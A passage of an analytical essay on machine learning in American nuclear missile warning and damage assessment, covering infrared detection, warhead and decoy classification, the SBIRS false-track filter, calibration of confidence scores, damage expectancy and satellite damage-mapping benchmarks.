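Many American warning satellites orbit about 22,000 miles up, where each can watch one region continuously. A burning rocket appears as a dot from that distance. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), a review, lists two difficulties in detecting such small targets: the signal is weak compared with the noise, and the target has no distinct texture. Software can identify a car in a photograph by its wheels and windows, but it has only position and brightness to use when classifying a dot.

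The first step is to remove the background. A simple method is to subtract each image from the next, R_t = |I_t − I_(t−1)|, so that whatever stays the same cancels out. *Spatio-Temporal Residual Attention Network for Satellite-Based Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) uses this subtraction as the first stage of a neural network for detecting aircraft in satellite video.

Older software compares the remainder with a threshold. In a hypothetical million-pixel image, the noise left after subtraction follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7 units. If the software flags every pixel that brightens by more than four standard deviations, or 28 units, noise alone causes about 32 false detections per image. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations, or 35 units, reduces this to about one every three or four images, but the software then usually misses a launch that brightens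 its pixel by only 30 units.

Next, the software joins detections into a track by predicting where the object should appear in the following image and looking for a detection nearby. If the search area is 100 pixels and the threshold is four standard deviations, random noise has about a 0.3% chance of producing a second false detection there in the next image, and the same chance of producing a third in the image after that. Requiring three detections in a row would therefore produce one false track in about 3,000 images, or roughly three a day at one image every ten seconds. Sunlight on the edge of a cloud is harder to reject than random noise because it persists and drifts, so one false detection makes the next more likely.

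Clutter is a bigger problem for satellites in low orbit because the ground moves quickly beneath them. The Pentagon is building a network of at least 300 such satellites. *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes how they will process images. A computer on board finds detections, forms a track that records position, motion and brightness, and sends the track to the ground in a standard message. The track is two-dimensional because a single satellite measures direction but not distance. To locate the missile in three dimensions, ground software can combine the directions from two satellites, or it can assume the typical flight profile of the suspected missile type, which gives the wrong position if the type is wrong.

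The burn time of each stage, the missile's acceleration and its brightness are all evidence of its type. The spectrum of the exhaust may also help. *Identification of Rocket Motor Characteristics from Infrared Emission Spectra* used neural networks, among other methods, to predict a rocket's design parameters from its plume. Software finds the launch point by extending the missile's track backward to the ground, and a launch point in a known silo field is also good evidence of the type.

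Predicting where a missile will land is more sensitive to measurement error. A ballistic missile coasts once its engines stop, so its position and velocity at that moment determine where it lands. On the most efficient path to a target 10,000 kilometres away, it is travelling at about 7.2 kilometres per second when the engines stop. An error of 0.1% in that speed, or about 7 metres per second, moves the predicted impact by about 43 kilometres. With that error, staff could tell that the missile was heading for the silo fields of North Dakota, but not for which silo. A missile that carries several warheads can also release them towards different targets, so the early prediction covers an area.

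The calculation fails for weapons that manoeuvre. *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (2025) applies a neural network to this problem, using a path that drops sharply into the atmosphere and undulates before steadying towards the target. A network can learn to predict regular undulations, but an attacker can program a turn that the earlier path gives no sign of.

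### Warheads, debris and decoys

After the engines stop, the satellites lose their brightest signal. *An Overview of Sensors for Long Range Missile Defense* explains that an object's thermal radiation peaks at shorter wavelengths as the object heats up. A warhead near room temperature radiates weakly and at much longer wavelengths than a flame, so identifying which objects are warheads depends heavily on radar.

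One tool is the high-resolution range profile, a plot of echo strength against distance along the radar's line of sight. It contains information about an object's shape and dimensions, according to *Radar HRRP Sequence Target Recognition Based on a Lightweight Spatiotemporal Fusion Network*. The viewing angle makes length hard to judge, because a two-metre object tilted 60 degrees from the line of sight looks one metre long. There is also little data early in a flight. *Space Target Classification Improvement by Generating Micro-Doppler Signatures Considering Incident Angle* gives a figure of 10 to 20 radar measurements while the engines burn.

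A classifier can also use motion to tell objects apart. A warhead spins about its axis while the axis slowly traces a cone, a motion called precession, whereas broken pieces of rocket tumble. A surface moving towards the radar at speed v shifts the frequency of the echo by 2v/λ, where λ is the wavelength. At 1 metre per second and a wavelength of 3 centimetres, the shift is about 67 cycles per second. The classifier can learn how these shifts change over time.

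The open papers disagree about how decoys move. *Classification of Space Objects by Using Deep Learning with Micro-Doppler Signature Images* assumes that they tumble like debris, whereas *A Weighted Decision-Level Fusion Architecture for Ballistic Target Classification in Midcourse Phase* assumes that they precess like warheads. Both assumptions could be right for different decoys, since the attacker decides how to build them. But a classifier trained on tumbling decoys might well label precessing ones as warheads, and testing it only on tumbling decoys would not reveal this error.

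### Estimating the size of an attack

To estimate the scale of an attack, staff combine the number of tracks with the missile types, the warheads each type can carry and the predicted impact areas. An early count may be too low because missiles that rise close together can merge into one track and missiles that have not yet launched are missing. False tracks raise the count, as does the "double release" that Strategic Command listed among its reporting errors.

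Misclassifying a missile's type can cause a large error in the estimated number of warheads. If software correctly detects ten single-warhead missiles but classifies them as a type that carries ten warheads each, the estimate rises from 10 warheads to 100. These errors don't average out, because a classifier that misclassifies one missile of a given type will probably misclassify the other nine.

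When decoys far outnumber warheads, even a small error rate can greatly inflate the warhead count. If there are 20 warheads and 200 decoys, a classifier that labels each kind of object correctly 95% of the time would label 29 objects as warheads, of which 19 are warheads and 10 are decoys. An analyst who knows the error rates can correct the count. If all 220 objects were decoys, 11 would be labeled as warheads, and each warhead in place of a decoy adds 0.9 to the expected count, so the corrected estimate is (29 − 11) / 0.9 = 20. But if the decoys are of an unfamiliar design and the classifier mislabels 10% of them, it would label 39 objects as warheads, and the same correction would give about 31.

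How much such errors matter depends on the decision. Chambers and colleagues argue that only a massive attack would press a president to launch quickly. If so, mistaking 200 warheads for 300 might not change the choice, but mistaking two for 200 could. Independent errors on single tracks are unlikely to inflate a count that much, but a misread missile type, a flood of decoys or a fault in the software that merges tracks could. Tests that report accuracy per object do not measure the error in the total count.

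### The SBIRS false-track filter

The best-documented use of machine learning on American warning data is a filter for the Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the satellites that replaced the Defense Support Program. The Space Force has now retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites (Albon, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, 2026). Most public information about the filter comes from *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), an article from the press office of Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force.

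Personnel follow more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. A team at the command proposed a learned classifier, False Track Reduction using Machine Learning, to reduce the false alarms. It uses dozens of features of each track, such as speed and altitude, to classify the track as real or false. In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 tracks, the team found that the classifier could remove 80% of the false ones "without discarding any real-world events".

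The defence company Northrop Grumman developed the software, and Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* repeats the main figures. The company's product page, *Ground Systems*, puts the reduction at 70% and calls the software a "concept". The page may be older, but the discrepancy is a reason not to treat 80% as settled. The table shows what the different figures would imply if the filter never discarded a real launch. Its last row is hypothetical.

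| False tracks removed | False tracks left per launch | Chance that a surviving track is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 0.08% |
| 70% | 360 | 0.28% |
| 80% | 240 | 0.41% |
| 99% | 12 | 7.7% |

At 80%, passing the filter makes the odds that a track is real five times higher. That adds very little certainty, so a surviving track still needs other checks before anyone treats it as a warning of attack. The filter helps more by reducing workload. If crews look at all 6,500 events, they handle about nine an hour, and the filter would cut that to about two.

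The team reported no missed launches, but the claim omits the number of real launches in the test, which is needed to interpret that result. At the operational ratio, 100,000 tracks would contain only about 83 real launches. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, zero misses among 83 launches would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to 3.6%. The team may have added many more launches from the archives, but it would need about 3,000 without a miss to show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000. Sodders also gives no results by missile type or for dim and unusual launches, and does not specify whether the team tested the software on launches held back from training.

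The published counts are hard to reconcile. With 1,200 false alarms per real event, 6,500 potential events a month would include five or six real ones, yet Hayes reports that the Colorado station usually handles six to twenty missiles in a quiet shift. Perhaps the command counts a whole barrage as one event, or the two figures come from different stages of processing. Until someone explains what each figure counts, the 0.4% only illustrates the arithmetic and is not a measured property of American warning.

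It is also unclear whether operators see tracks that the filter judges false. In an interview with the trade publication C4ISRNET, John Stengel of Northrop Grumman described software that marks doubtful tracks but still shows them to an operator, who decides. Sodders, however, describes a reduction in the false events that operators see. Hiding doubtful tracks would save operators more work, but they might never learn that the software had rejected a real launch. If they saw every doubtful track, they could catch that mistake.

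Stengel also said that developers must add new foreign weapons to the training data as they appear, which implies that the filter may do worse on a new missile until developers have examples of it. He expected false tracks to increase as sensors become more sensitive.

### Whether the filter entered service

Space Systems Command planned to accept the filter for operations by the second quarter of fiscal year 2025, which ended in March 2025. Neither the Space Force nor Northrop Grumman appears to have announced its acceptance. The Space Force has also been introducing a new ground system, Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), which processes data from SBIRS and is meant to do the same for SBIRS's successors. Space Systems Command's *USSF strengthens Missile Warning Mission with FORGE Enterprise OPIR solution effort award* describes FORGE's framework as a platform on which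 different suppliers can run their applications.

A warning squadron in Colorado accepted the second FORGE delivery on 23 September 2025. It included mission data processing, the software that turns sensor data into warning information. Space Operations Command's announcement of the delivery did not mention Northrop Grumman's filter. A different company, SciTec, develops FORGE and has advertised "AI/ML throughout the stack" (SciTec, 2025). The company has since announced that FORGE took in data from another satellite, which has a wide field of view, according to Defense Daily's *Firefly Aerospace Says Space Systems Command Using FORGE for WFOV Satellite*.

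Judging by the developer's claims, American missile warning probably uses some form of machine learning today. Northrop Grumman's filter may be running in the older SBIRS software, it may have become an application inside FORGE, or SciTec's processing may have made it unnecessary. SciTec also claims that FORGE is dramatically more sensitive and can detect stealthier threats sooner, but it gives no false-alarm rate, so the gain could have come from better processing or only from a lower detection threshold.

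### What open studies have tested

Academic papers give more detail than military announcements, but mostly about simulated objects. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Simulation and Time-Series Classification of Ground-Based Infrared Radiant-Intensity Sequences*, simulated cones, cylinders and prisms that precess or tumble in space. For each object they calculated how much of its surface faced an observer on the ground, how warm that surface was and how much of its radiation the atmosphere absorbed. They produced 5,120 brightness curves, each 80 seconds long, divided equally among eight classes.

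Their neural network identified the correct class 86% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing, which is respectable for a single flickering point of light. The team also tested the network with artificial noise. But the simulation starts every object at the same temperature and the same phase of its motion, and the signal leaves out the detector's response and the dimming caused by distance, so accuracy on real objects would probably be lower. Waiting 80 seconds for an answer would also be a long delay during an attack.

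*On the Classification of Intermediate Range Missiles During Launch*, a master's thesis at Auburn University, compared neural networks with support vector machines, which separate classes by drawing the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. The support vector machines correctly identified every missile in the test set. But the test used simulated flight data, so the result may show only that the simulated missile types were easy to tell apart.

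The satellite video study covered an earlier step, detection, and reported better accuracy than rival methods, particularly for small, dim targets. It came from the PLA Rocket Force University of Engineering, which belongs to the branch of the Chinese military that operates land-based nuclear missiles. This is some evidence of interest in the technique, though the paper is about aircraft and contains nothing about China's warning system. Detecting an aircraft also differs from detecting a launch, because an aircraft moves slowly across the image and lacks a rocket's enormous flare.

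None of these results shows how a classifier behaves on a missile its developers have never seen, which is the most important question for warning. Research on radar images of ground targets offers a useful test design. *Research on SAR Image Target Recognition Method Based on Multi-Dimensional Feature Fusion* compared images taken at a radar angle of 17 degrees with others taken at 15 and 30 degrees, added increasing noise, and then trained the software on one collection of images and tested it on another. The paper claims that its method reduces the loss of accuracy under such changes, which implies that accuracy does fall when conditions change. Missile-warning developers could run an equivalent test by leaving an entire missile type, satellite or region out of the training data and testing on it. Publishing those results would be more useful than raising accuracy on familiar objects by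 another percentage point.

### A request for faster fusion

The Pentagon wants tools that do much more than filter tracks. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), its office for buying commercial technology, invited companies to propose software that combines many kinds of data on space and missile threats. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* lists what officials want and isn't evidence that any company can deliver it. One reason it gives for the project is that existing tools have trouble distinguishing objects that are close together, which also causes errors in estimates of attack size.

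The software would classify an event and attribute it to a particular actor or platform, using inputs including live video, satellite images, radar, other sensor feeds and classified intelligence reports. The result must reach a display within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. Alerts must include confidence scores, the reasoning behind the alerts and the origin of the data. Some alerts would go to analysts, and others could feed automated workflows directly through machine-to-machine links.

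*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) connects the project with missile defence, where operators must quickly decide how to use scarce interceptors. Automation is easier to justify there than in nuclear command, because a wasted interceptor is a much smaller loss than a mistaken nuclear launch. DIU does not mention nuclear decisions, but missile warning and missile defence share many sensors, so an alert produced for one could easily reach people working on the other. Combining radar, infrared and intelligence reports into a single score would also make those sources less independent.

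DIU's solicitation gives a figure for speed but sets no maximum rate of missed launches or false alarms. DIU counts benchmark evidence of better accuracy and a demonstrated ability to validate models on representative cases as advantages for a bidder, but does not require them. Bidders must supply documents that let the government evaluate their models and data, and officials may set error limits later or in classified papers. Officials would also need classified tests, because companies will first demonstrate their products in an unclassified environment.

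On Blair's schedule, warning teams state their confidence four minutes after launch, and the five-second limit can save only part of that time. Much of it is spent waiting for the missile to fly far enough for sensors to identify it, and faster software cannot shorten a rocket stage's burn or bring the missile above a radar's horizon sooner.

### Confidence scores on unfamiliar data

The confidence scores that DIU wants are useful only if they are calibrated, and calibration commonly fails in two ways. The easier one to fix is a change in how often real launches occur. Suppose developers train a filter on equal numbers of real and false tracks, and its scores are calibrated on that mixture. A score of 99% then means the odds are 99 to 1 that the track is real. In operation, with 1,200 false tracks for each real one, the odds for the same track are 99 to 1,200, a probability of under 8%. Engineers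 can correct for this if they know the true ratio, although the ratio could change abruptly in a war.

Unfamiliar missiles are harder to classify. A classifier for several missile types usually computes a value z for each type and converts it to a score by dividing e^z by the sum of e^z over all types. The scores for the known types always add up to 1, even when the missile is none of them. If a missile's values for three types are 4, 1 and 0, the first type gets a score of 94%. If a new missile burns brighter and longer than anything in the training data, and this doubles the values to 8, 2 and 0, the score for the first type rises to 99.7%, though the new missile is less like the training examples than the first missile was.

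Engineers often adjust overconfident classifiers by dividing the z values by a constant chosen with spare data. Dividing by 2 would bring the new missile's score back to 94%, which is still far too high for a wrong answer. Engineers can also train several models and treat disagreement among them as a sign of unfamiliar data, or add an "unknown" category for tracks that resemble no known type. Both remedies are sensible but can fail if the new missile's track resembles that of a known type.

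Checking the highest scores takes a lot of real data. Among 100 tracks scored at 99%, about one should be wrong. If the true error rate were 3%, three times too high, a test of 100 tracks would still show one error or none about a fifth of the time. The next generation of American satellites, which GAO expects to be more sensitive than SBIRS, will make part of the existing archive out of date. Developers will then have to repeat these checks with new data while they are still learning how the new sensors behave.

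### Deception

Unlike noise, an enemy can adapt to a classifier. An enemy who wants to hide an attack, exaggerate it or confuse the defenders will look for conditions in which the classifier performs badly. A classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary data could be much less accurate on data an enemy chose, and testing it on ordinary data would not show the difference.

Research on radar recognition under jamming is less developed than research on accuracy. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) observes that most methods for classifying range profiles still assume a clean or mildly corrupted signal. Jamming mixes with the target's echo and makes it harder to extract information about the target. The study's method recognises the target and the jamming together. For warning purposes, this seems a better aim than forcing a type label onto every echo, because an officer can act on knowing that someone is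 jamming the radar even when the software cannot identify the object.

Physics limits deception, since it is hard to imitate the heat and acceleration of a large rocket without launching one. Smaller differences, such as that between a warhead and a decoy, are easier to disguise, so deception is probably a greater threat to the estimate of an attack's size than to the detection of a large missile launch. Defenders can appoint a team to try to fool the classifier before an enemy does. The number of successful attempts would be useful to report alongside ordinary accuracy, but failed attempts are less reassuring if the team was not inventive.

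## Predicting and assessing nuclear damage

After counting the missiles in an attack, staff must predict what those missiles will destroy and what a retaliatory strike would destroy. While the attack is on its way, the defenders know their own cities and bases well but must infer the attacker's weapons from a few minutes of sensor data, so an error in the missile count causes an error in the damage forecast. Planners considering retaliation know their own weapons and can do most of the arithmetic months ahead. After any weapon explodes, analysts use detectors and satellite images to find out what is left standing.

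Engineers could use machine learning for all of this, but the most detailed open test results are for satellite images of natural disasters, accidents and conventional wars.

### Damage expectancy

Damage expectancy, the planners' estimate of a weapon's chance of doing the required damage, rests on tests that the American armed services run under Strategic Instruction 526-01, which Strategic Command issued in June 2020. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, sets out the formula from a redacted copy:

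Damage expectancy = probability of arrival × probability of damage

The probability of arrival is the product of the chances that the weapon survives until launch, that it works, that it gets past any defences and, apparently, that it does not hit high ground on the way. The chance that it works is called weapon system reliability. The services estimate it mainly from operational tests, and it excludes the effects of anything an enemy does. The probability of damage depends on the weapon's power and accuracy, the height of the explosion, and the size, strength and position of the target.

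Damage calculations represent a weapon's accuracy by its circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half of all shots would land. If misses follow the same bell curve in every direction, the chance of landing within a distance r of the aim point is 1 − 0.5^((r/CEP)²). For a distance 1.5 times the CEP planners assumed, that chance is 79%, but it falls to 66% if the true CEP is 20% larger.

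Errors in the separate factors also compound when planners multiply them. Suppose a hypothetical weapon has a 0.9 chance each of surviving until launch, working, and getting past defences, and a 0.8 chance of causing the specified damage. Ignoring terrain, its damage expectancy is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.58. The result falls to 0.46 if every factor is really 0.05 lower, and rises to 0.73 if every factor is 0.05 higher. Independent errors would partly cancel, and with a standard error of 0.05 in each factor the result would usually lie between about 0.52 and 0.65. But one mistaken assumption, such as that peacetime tests resemble war, could push all four factors in the same direction.

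An error of 0.05 is a reasonable assumption. If a weapon succeeds in 18 of 20 tests, the 95% confidence interval for its reliability runs from about 0.68 to 0.99. Narrowing that interval to 0.05 either side of 0.9 would take nearly 140 tests. The instruction requires initial tests that estimate each factor to a stated precision, then annual tests that can detect a decline, but Strategic Command redacted the numbers that would show how precise the tests must be.

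The formula also omits the chance that crews fail to carry out a launch order. The services separately estimate the probability that crews receive a valid order and complete every step in time. Strategic Command uses that estimate to find weaknesses but not to calculate weapon reliability or arrival. Hayes gives the example of a missile with a reliability of 0.90 whose crew has a 0.85 chance of receiving the order and acting on it, for a combined probability of 0.765. The same 0.85 would lower the invented weapon's damage expectancy from 0.58 to 0.50.

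Hayes fears that this omission gives commanders false confidence and makes them readier to use nuclear weapons. The omission is defensible when planners compare options that depend on the same communications, because a lost order would stop all of them, but it misleads if an adviser tells a president that the figure is the chance that a strike will succeed. The missing factor would be hard to estimate, however. Hayes cites a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later the US defense secretary, who argued that communications under nuclear attack would fail and recover from moment to moment, so no single probability could describe them. A model trained on peacetime records of radio links would have the same problem.

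### From an explosion to casualties

Damage expectancy describes one target. Analysts need physics codes to estimate what happens to a city. These programs calculate an explosion's effects from physical laws and experimental data.

A detailed blast code divides the air and ground into small cells. It calculates how mass, momentum and energy move between neighbouring cells during a very short interval, and repeats this until the pressure wave has passed. Smaller cells reproduce the wave and its reflections off buildings more accurately but require much more computation. Halving the cell width in three dimensions produces eight times as many cells and usually requires intervals half as long, so the simulation takes 16 times as much computation.

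The heat of the flash starts fires. In clear air, the heat reaching each square metre falls with the square of the distance, and a computer code compares it with the amount needed to ignite curtains, paper or dry wood. The spread of fire is much harder to calculate, because small fires may die out or merge into one very large fire, depending on the fuel, the weather, the rubble and broken gas pipes.

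Fallout codes estimate how much radioactive debris the explosion lifts and how large the particles are, then use winds at several altitudes to calculate where the particles settle. An error in the wind direction can place the heaviest predicted fallout over the wrong town. By a common rule of thumb, the radiation level from fallout drops tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion.

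Casualty estimates combine these effects with a population map. Suppose 10,000 people live where the chance of death is 90%, another 40,000 where it is 50%, and 100,000 where it is 10%. The expected number of deaths is 9,000 + 20,000 + 10,000, or 39,000. If the true chance for the last group is 20%, the total rises to 49,000. An error in the area with the mildest effects can therefore change the total substantially, and the chance of death there depends on factors that a code may model crudely, such as whether people are indoors and whether hospitals still have power.

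### Learned surrogates

A surrogate is a fast model that approximates a slow one. Developers run the slow model many times with different inputs, such as distance, wind and building type, and then train a neural network or another statistical model to reproduce the outputs. The surrogate estimates the output for new inputs with one short calculation instead of stepping through millions of cells.

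Suppose a slow code gives heat as 100/x² at distance x, in arbitrary units, and has been run only at distances 2 and 3, giving 25 and 11.1. A surrogate that draws a straight line through these points gives 18.1 at distance 2.5, where the code would give 16. At distance 4 the line gives −2.8, an impossible amount of heat, where the code would give 6.25. A neural network fits curves to many more points, but its training runs do not constrain it outside the range they cover. *Roadmap for warm dense matter physics* (2025) finds that surrogates generally interpolate well within the physics in their training data, and that complicated systems need far more data.

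*Machine learning-assisted surrogate construction for full-core fuel performance analysis* (2021) describes surrogates that run at least 1,000 times faster than FRAPCON, a code that predicts how fuel behaves in a nuclear power reactor. But the learned models were more accurate than conventional lookup tables only for quantities that involve complicated physics. For other quantities, the tables were both simpler and more accurate. Military planners already use such tables for blast, so a learned model may add little there.

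Explosions are a closer comparison to nuclear damage than reactor fuel is. *Deep Learning-Based Prediction of High Explosive Induced Fluid Dynamics* (2025) trained neural networks to reproduce DYSMAS, a code that simulates conventional underwater explosions. The networks matched DYSMAS closely, but the study did not compare them with real explosions. It relies instead on DYSMAS's long record of validation across many underwater explosions. That is reasonable for DYSMAS, but no code for nuclear explosions over modern cities can have such a record. *Efficient Neural Surrogates for Linear Radiation Transport* (2026) applies the technique to two standard test problems about how radiation passes through materials, and publishes its code, training data and reference solver. Outsiders can therefore measure the surrogates' errors, which they could not do with a classified code.

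A surrogate model inherits the errors of the code it is trained on. *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (2025) separates the error caused by missing or inaccurate physics in a code from the error a surrogate adds when it interpolates between the code's runs. If a code predicts that an explosion will destroy 100 buildings, the surrogate predicts 101, and the explosion destroys 150, the surrogate's prediction is 1% above the code's but 33% below the actual number. The 1% measures only how closely the surrogate matches the code, so a developer who reports it alone leaves out the code's own error.

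Speed is also less useful for retaliatory options that planners have already written, because they can run a slow code on those in advance. A surrogate would help more with an incoming attack, since no one will have calculated the effects of that exact combination of weapons, or with fallout under current winds. Even then, the missile count and the attacker's aims may be so uncertain that a faster calculation adds little.

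### Too few explosions to check against

Two cities have suffered nuclear attack, both in August 1945. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1963, and China carried out the last atmospheric test in 1980. Most atmospheric tests were over deserts, remote islands or the Arctic. They produced good measurements of pressure and heat, and some of how test structures responded, but no data on anything like a modern city, with its glass towers, buried gas pipes and dependence on electricity.

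Developers can validate parts of a prediction, such as the pressure at a given distance, better than the whole. They can also check blast calculations against large accidental explosions, though these produce no nuclear flash or fallout. Data from old nuclear tests are a weaker check than they seem, because scientists used many of the same measurements to build the codes. Agreement between a code and the data therefore shows little about conditions that the tests never covered.

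Critics also object that official estimates leave out some effects. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the sociologist Lynn Eden argued that American planners had for decades calculated blast damage in detail while largely ignoring fire, which could destroy a much larger area of a city. She attributed this more to the habits and expertise of the organisations involved than to the physics. A 1987 Air Force document that Hayes quotes is consistent with her account. It describes the code planners use for each target's strength, and the damage mechanisms it lists are two kinds of blast pressure and cratering.

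Planners preferred to calculate damage from blast because it is more predictable than fire. Counting only the effects that are sure to occur is sensible for someone who wants high confidence of destroying a particular structure, but it is misleading when an official needs to estimate how many people will die. A surrogate model trained on a blast-only code could not correct this, however many runs it learned from, because its training data would not include fire.

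Damage expectancy calculations can miss the collapse of infrastructure because they treat one facility at a time. The loss of a power station also stops water pumps, refrigerators and hospital equipment far outside the blast area. Climate effects are even further removed from these calculations. Since 1983, atmospheric scientists have argued that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests in countries that no weapon hit. Scientists still dispute the size of this effect, largely because it depends on how much soot the fires would produce, which is estimated using the same uncertain fire models.

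These omissions, along with the missing estimate of command reliability, can make a nuclear strike look more likely to succeed and less destructive than it would be.

### Detecting a detonation

A state under attack needs to know quickly whether a nuclear weapon has exploded, and where. An explosion in the atmosphere produces a characteristic double flash, because the shock wave briefly hides the fireball and then becomes transparent. American satellites carry optical sensors that look for this pattern, along with detectors for radiation and radio pulses. The pattern is distinctive but not always conclusive. In 1979 a Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic, and experts still disagree about whether it was a nuclear test.

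Strategic Command's 2011 instruction on missile warning, as Hayes describes it, also covers these reports. A ground system processes the satellite data and sends the results to users of strategic missile warning and to the Air Force centre that monitors nuclear explosions. Regional commanders outside North America report on attacks in their own areas. Strategic Command assesses detonations in space and takes over when a regional command cannot make an assessment. Staff must assess every detonation separately, even if they have already concluded that an attack is under way.

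Under the instruction, the warning network also sends event data over both a fast path that might not survive an attack and a slower one designed to survive longer, then removes the duplicate messages. This could be difficult in a war with many detonations. If the software failed to remove a duplicate, one explosion might be counted twice, and if it treated reports of two nearby explosions as duplicates, one would be missing from the record. A learned model that matched reports from several sensors would also have to determine which ones came from the same explosion.

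Ground stations detect explosions through vibrations in the earth, low-frequency sound in the air and sea, and radioactive particles. The largest public network is the International Monitoring System, set up to verify a ban on nuclear tests. In *NET-VISA* (2013), Arora, Russell and Sudderth tested a statistical model that uses the network's past recordings to estimate how often seismic events occur in each place and how well each station detects them. It then searches for the set of events that best explains all the signals. The model missed about 60% fewer events than the automated system then in use, and found some that human analysts had overlooked.

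That is a substantial improvement on real data, but nearly all the events were earthquakes recorded in peacetime by intact stations. In a nuclear war, signals from many explosions could overlap while stations and communications were failing. Particle samples can take days to reach a laboratory, so they help establish what happened but arrive too late for a decision that must be made in minutes.

### Damage in satellite images

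Analysts usually map damage by comparing images taken before and after an event. Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* that human experts still produce most emergency damage maps by eye. An overhead photograph shows a collapsed roof well but can miss a cracked wall or a collapse inside the building. Radar works at night and through cloud and smoke, which would matter after a nuclear attack, though its images are noisy and distorted.

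The standard benchmark for automated damage assessment is xBD, a 2019 dataset used in the xView2 contest. It contains about 850,000 building outlines from 19 disasters, and annotators gave each building one of four labels from "no damage" to "destroyed". Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery*, tested nine models on xBD. They scored each model by F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases it detects) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Averaged over the four labels, the models scored between 0.786 and 0.822.

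These scores overlook a serious weakness. Damaged buildings usually stand near other damaged buildings, so a model can score well by relying on the surrounding street. Every model missed between a third and a half of the damaged buildings whose neighbours were mostly intact. To test whether the surroundings were the cause, Guo and colleagues moved buildings into other scenes without changing the buildings' pixels. When they moved intact buildings into damaged areas, the models labelled 73–87% of them as damaged, excluding floods. When they moved damaged buildings among intact ones, the models recognised only 11–23% of them.

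Near a nuclear explosion almost everything would be rubble, so a model that judged each building by its surroundings would usually be right. It would fail for a strong building still standing among ruins, such as a shelter with people inside, and for scattered collapses at the edge of the damage, where rescuers might do the most good. Guo and colleagues added two small models, one of which receives only the building and a thin rim around it. This reduced errors on such exceptions by 8–18%, which is useful but leaves most of them uncorrected.

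The best open test of blast damage assessment comes from BRIGHT, a newer dataset that pairs photographs taken before an event with radar images from afterwards. It covers 14 events, including the 2020 explosion in Beirut, the 2021 explosions in Bata, Equatorial Guinea, and the war in Ukraine. In *BRIGHT*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) trained seven models on part of the data from these events and tested them on the rest. The best model labelled 96% of pixels correctly, but most pixels show no building.

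A stricter measure takes the area where the model's label and the true label overlap and divides it by the total area that either covers. On this measure, the best model scored 58% for destroyed buildings and 40% for damaged ones. The seven models' average scores across all labels, including the easy background, were 49–61% for Beirut, 39–41% for Bata and 41–47% for Ukraine. At Bata, models labelled some severely destroyed buildings as intact. An official relying on such a map could badly underestimate the effects of an explosion.

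### Disasters the models have not met

Even these results overstate how well the models would do on a new disaster, because the models had trained on images from the same events. The usual xBD scores have the same problem, since the dataset's main training and test sets are random splits of the same ten disasters, according to *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (2025). *Shortcut Learning in Geospatial Foundation Model Embeddings for Cross-Disaster Damage Assessment* (2026) measured how much this overlap helps. On a subset of the xView2 data, a method given only the disaster an image came from, not the image itself, ranked a damaged scene above an undamaged one 82% of the time.

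A 2026 contest based on BRIGHT tested teams' entries first on hidden images from events in the training data, then on a wildfire in California and a hurricane in Jamaica that were absent from it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level*, scored each entry from 0 to 1 on how well it found, outlined and labelled every building.

| Entry | Familiar events | New events |
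|---|---|---|
| Best score in each phase | 0.513 | 0.182 |
| Winner of the first phase | 0.513 | 0.069 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.184 | 0.021 |

The teams that led on familiar events lost 70–86% of their score on the new ones. A team's rank in the first phase also poorly predicted its rank in the second, so a buyer who chose the software with the best benchmark score could easily have chosen badly. The organisers caution that two events are a small sample, and that the new images also differed in sensor, season and place. However, other tests also found lower performance on unfamiliar events. *Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains* (2026) reports that performance fell significantly when models trained on xBD were tested on a flood, a hurricane and an earthquake from other datasets.

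The winning team partly overcame the problem by adapting its software to the new images. The team identified the type of disaster, changed the threshold for each damage label, and retrained the software on its own most confident answers. These steps, along with combining several models, raised the team's score from about 0.11 to 0.18. Its entry was the only ranked one to score above 0.1 on the wildfire, which destroyed most buildings and so resembled nuclear damage more closely than the hurricane did. Retraining on confident answers can reinforce confident mistakes, and the contest did not measure that risk.

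The contest was easier than real damage assessment in one respect, because the organisers had already aligned the photographs with the radar images. An alignment error of a few metres can shift one building's label onto the next. After a nuclear attack, analysts would have to align the images under time pressure, perhaps with damaged ground stations and few surviving landmarks.

Results from war zones are better when a model has local examples. *Changes in Gaza* (2025) reports an F1 score of 77% for building damage on a dataset made for that purpose. This suggests that software can help map damage in a long war, when analysts have time to label examples. It is much weaker evidence of how software would perform in the first hours of a new war, before analysts have had that time.

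Developers who wanted examples of nuclear damage would have to make synthetic images. An earlier group tried something similar for isolated damage by pasting single damaged buildings into intact scenes and retraining a model on the results. Guo and colleagues tested this approach and found that the retrained model detected 88% of the pasted buildings but did no better on real buildings that differed from their neighbours. They could discover this because they had real images to test it on, but no such images exist for nuclear damage to a modern city.

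## Forecasting attack and inferring intent

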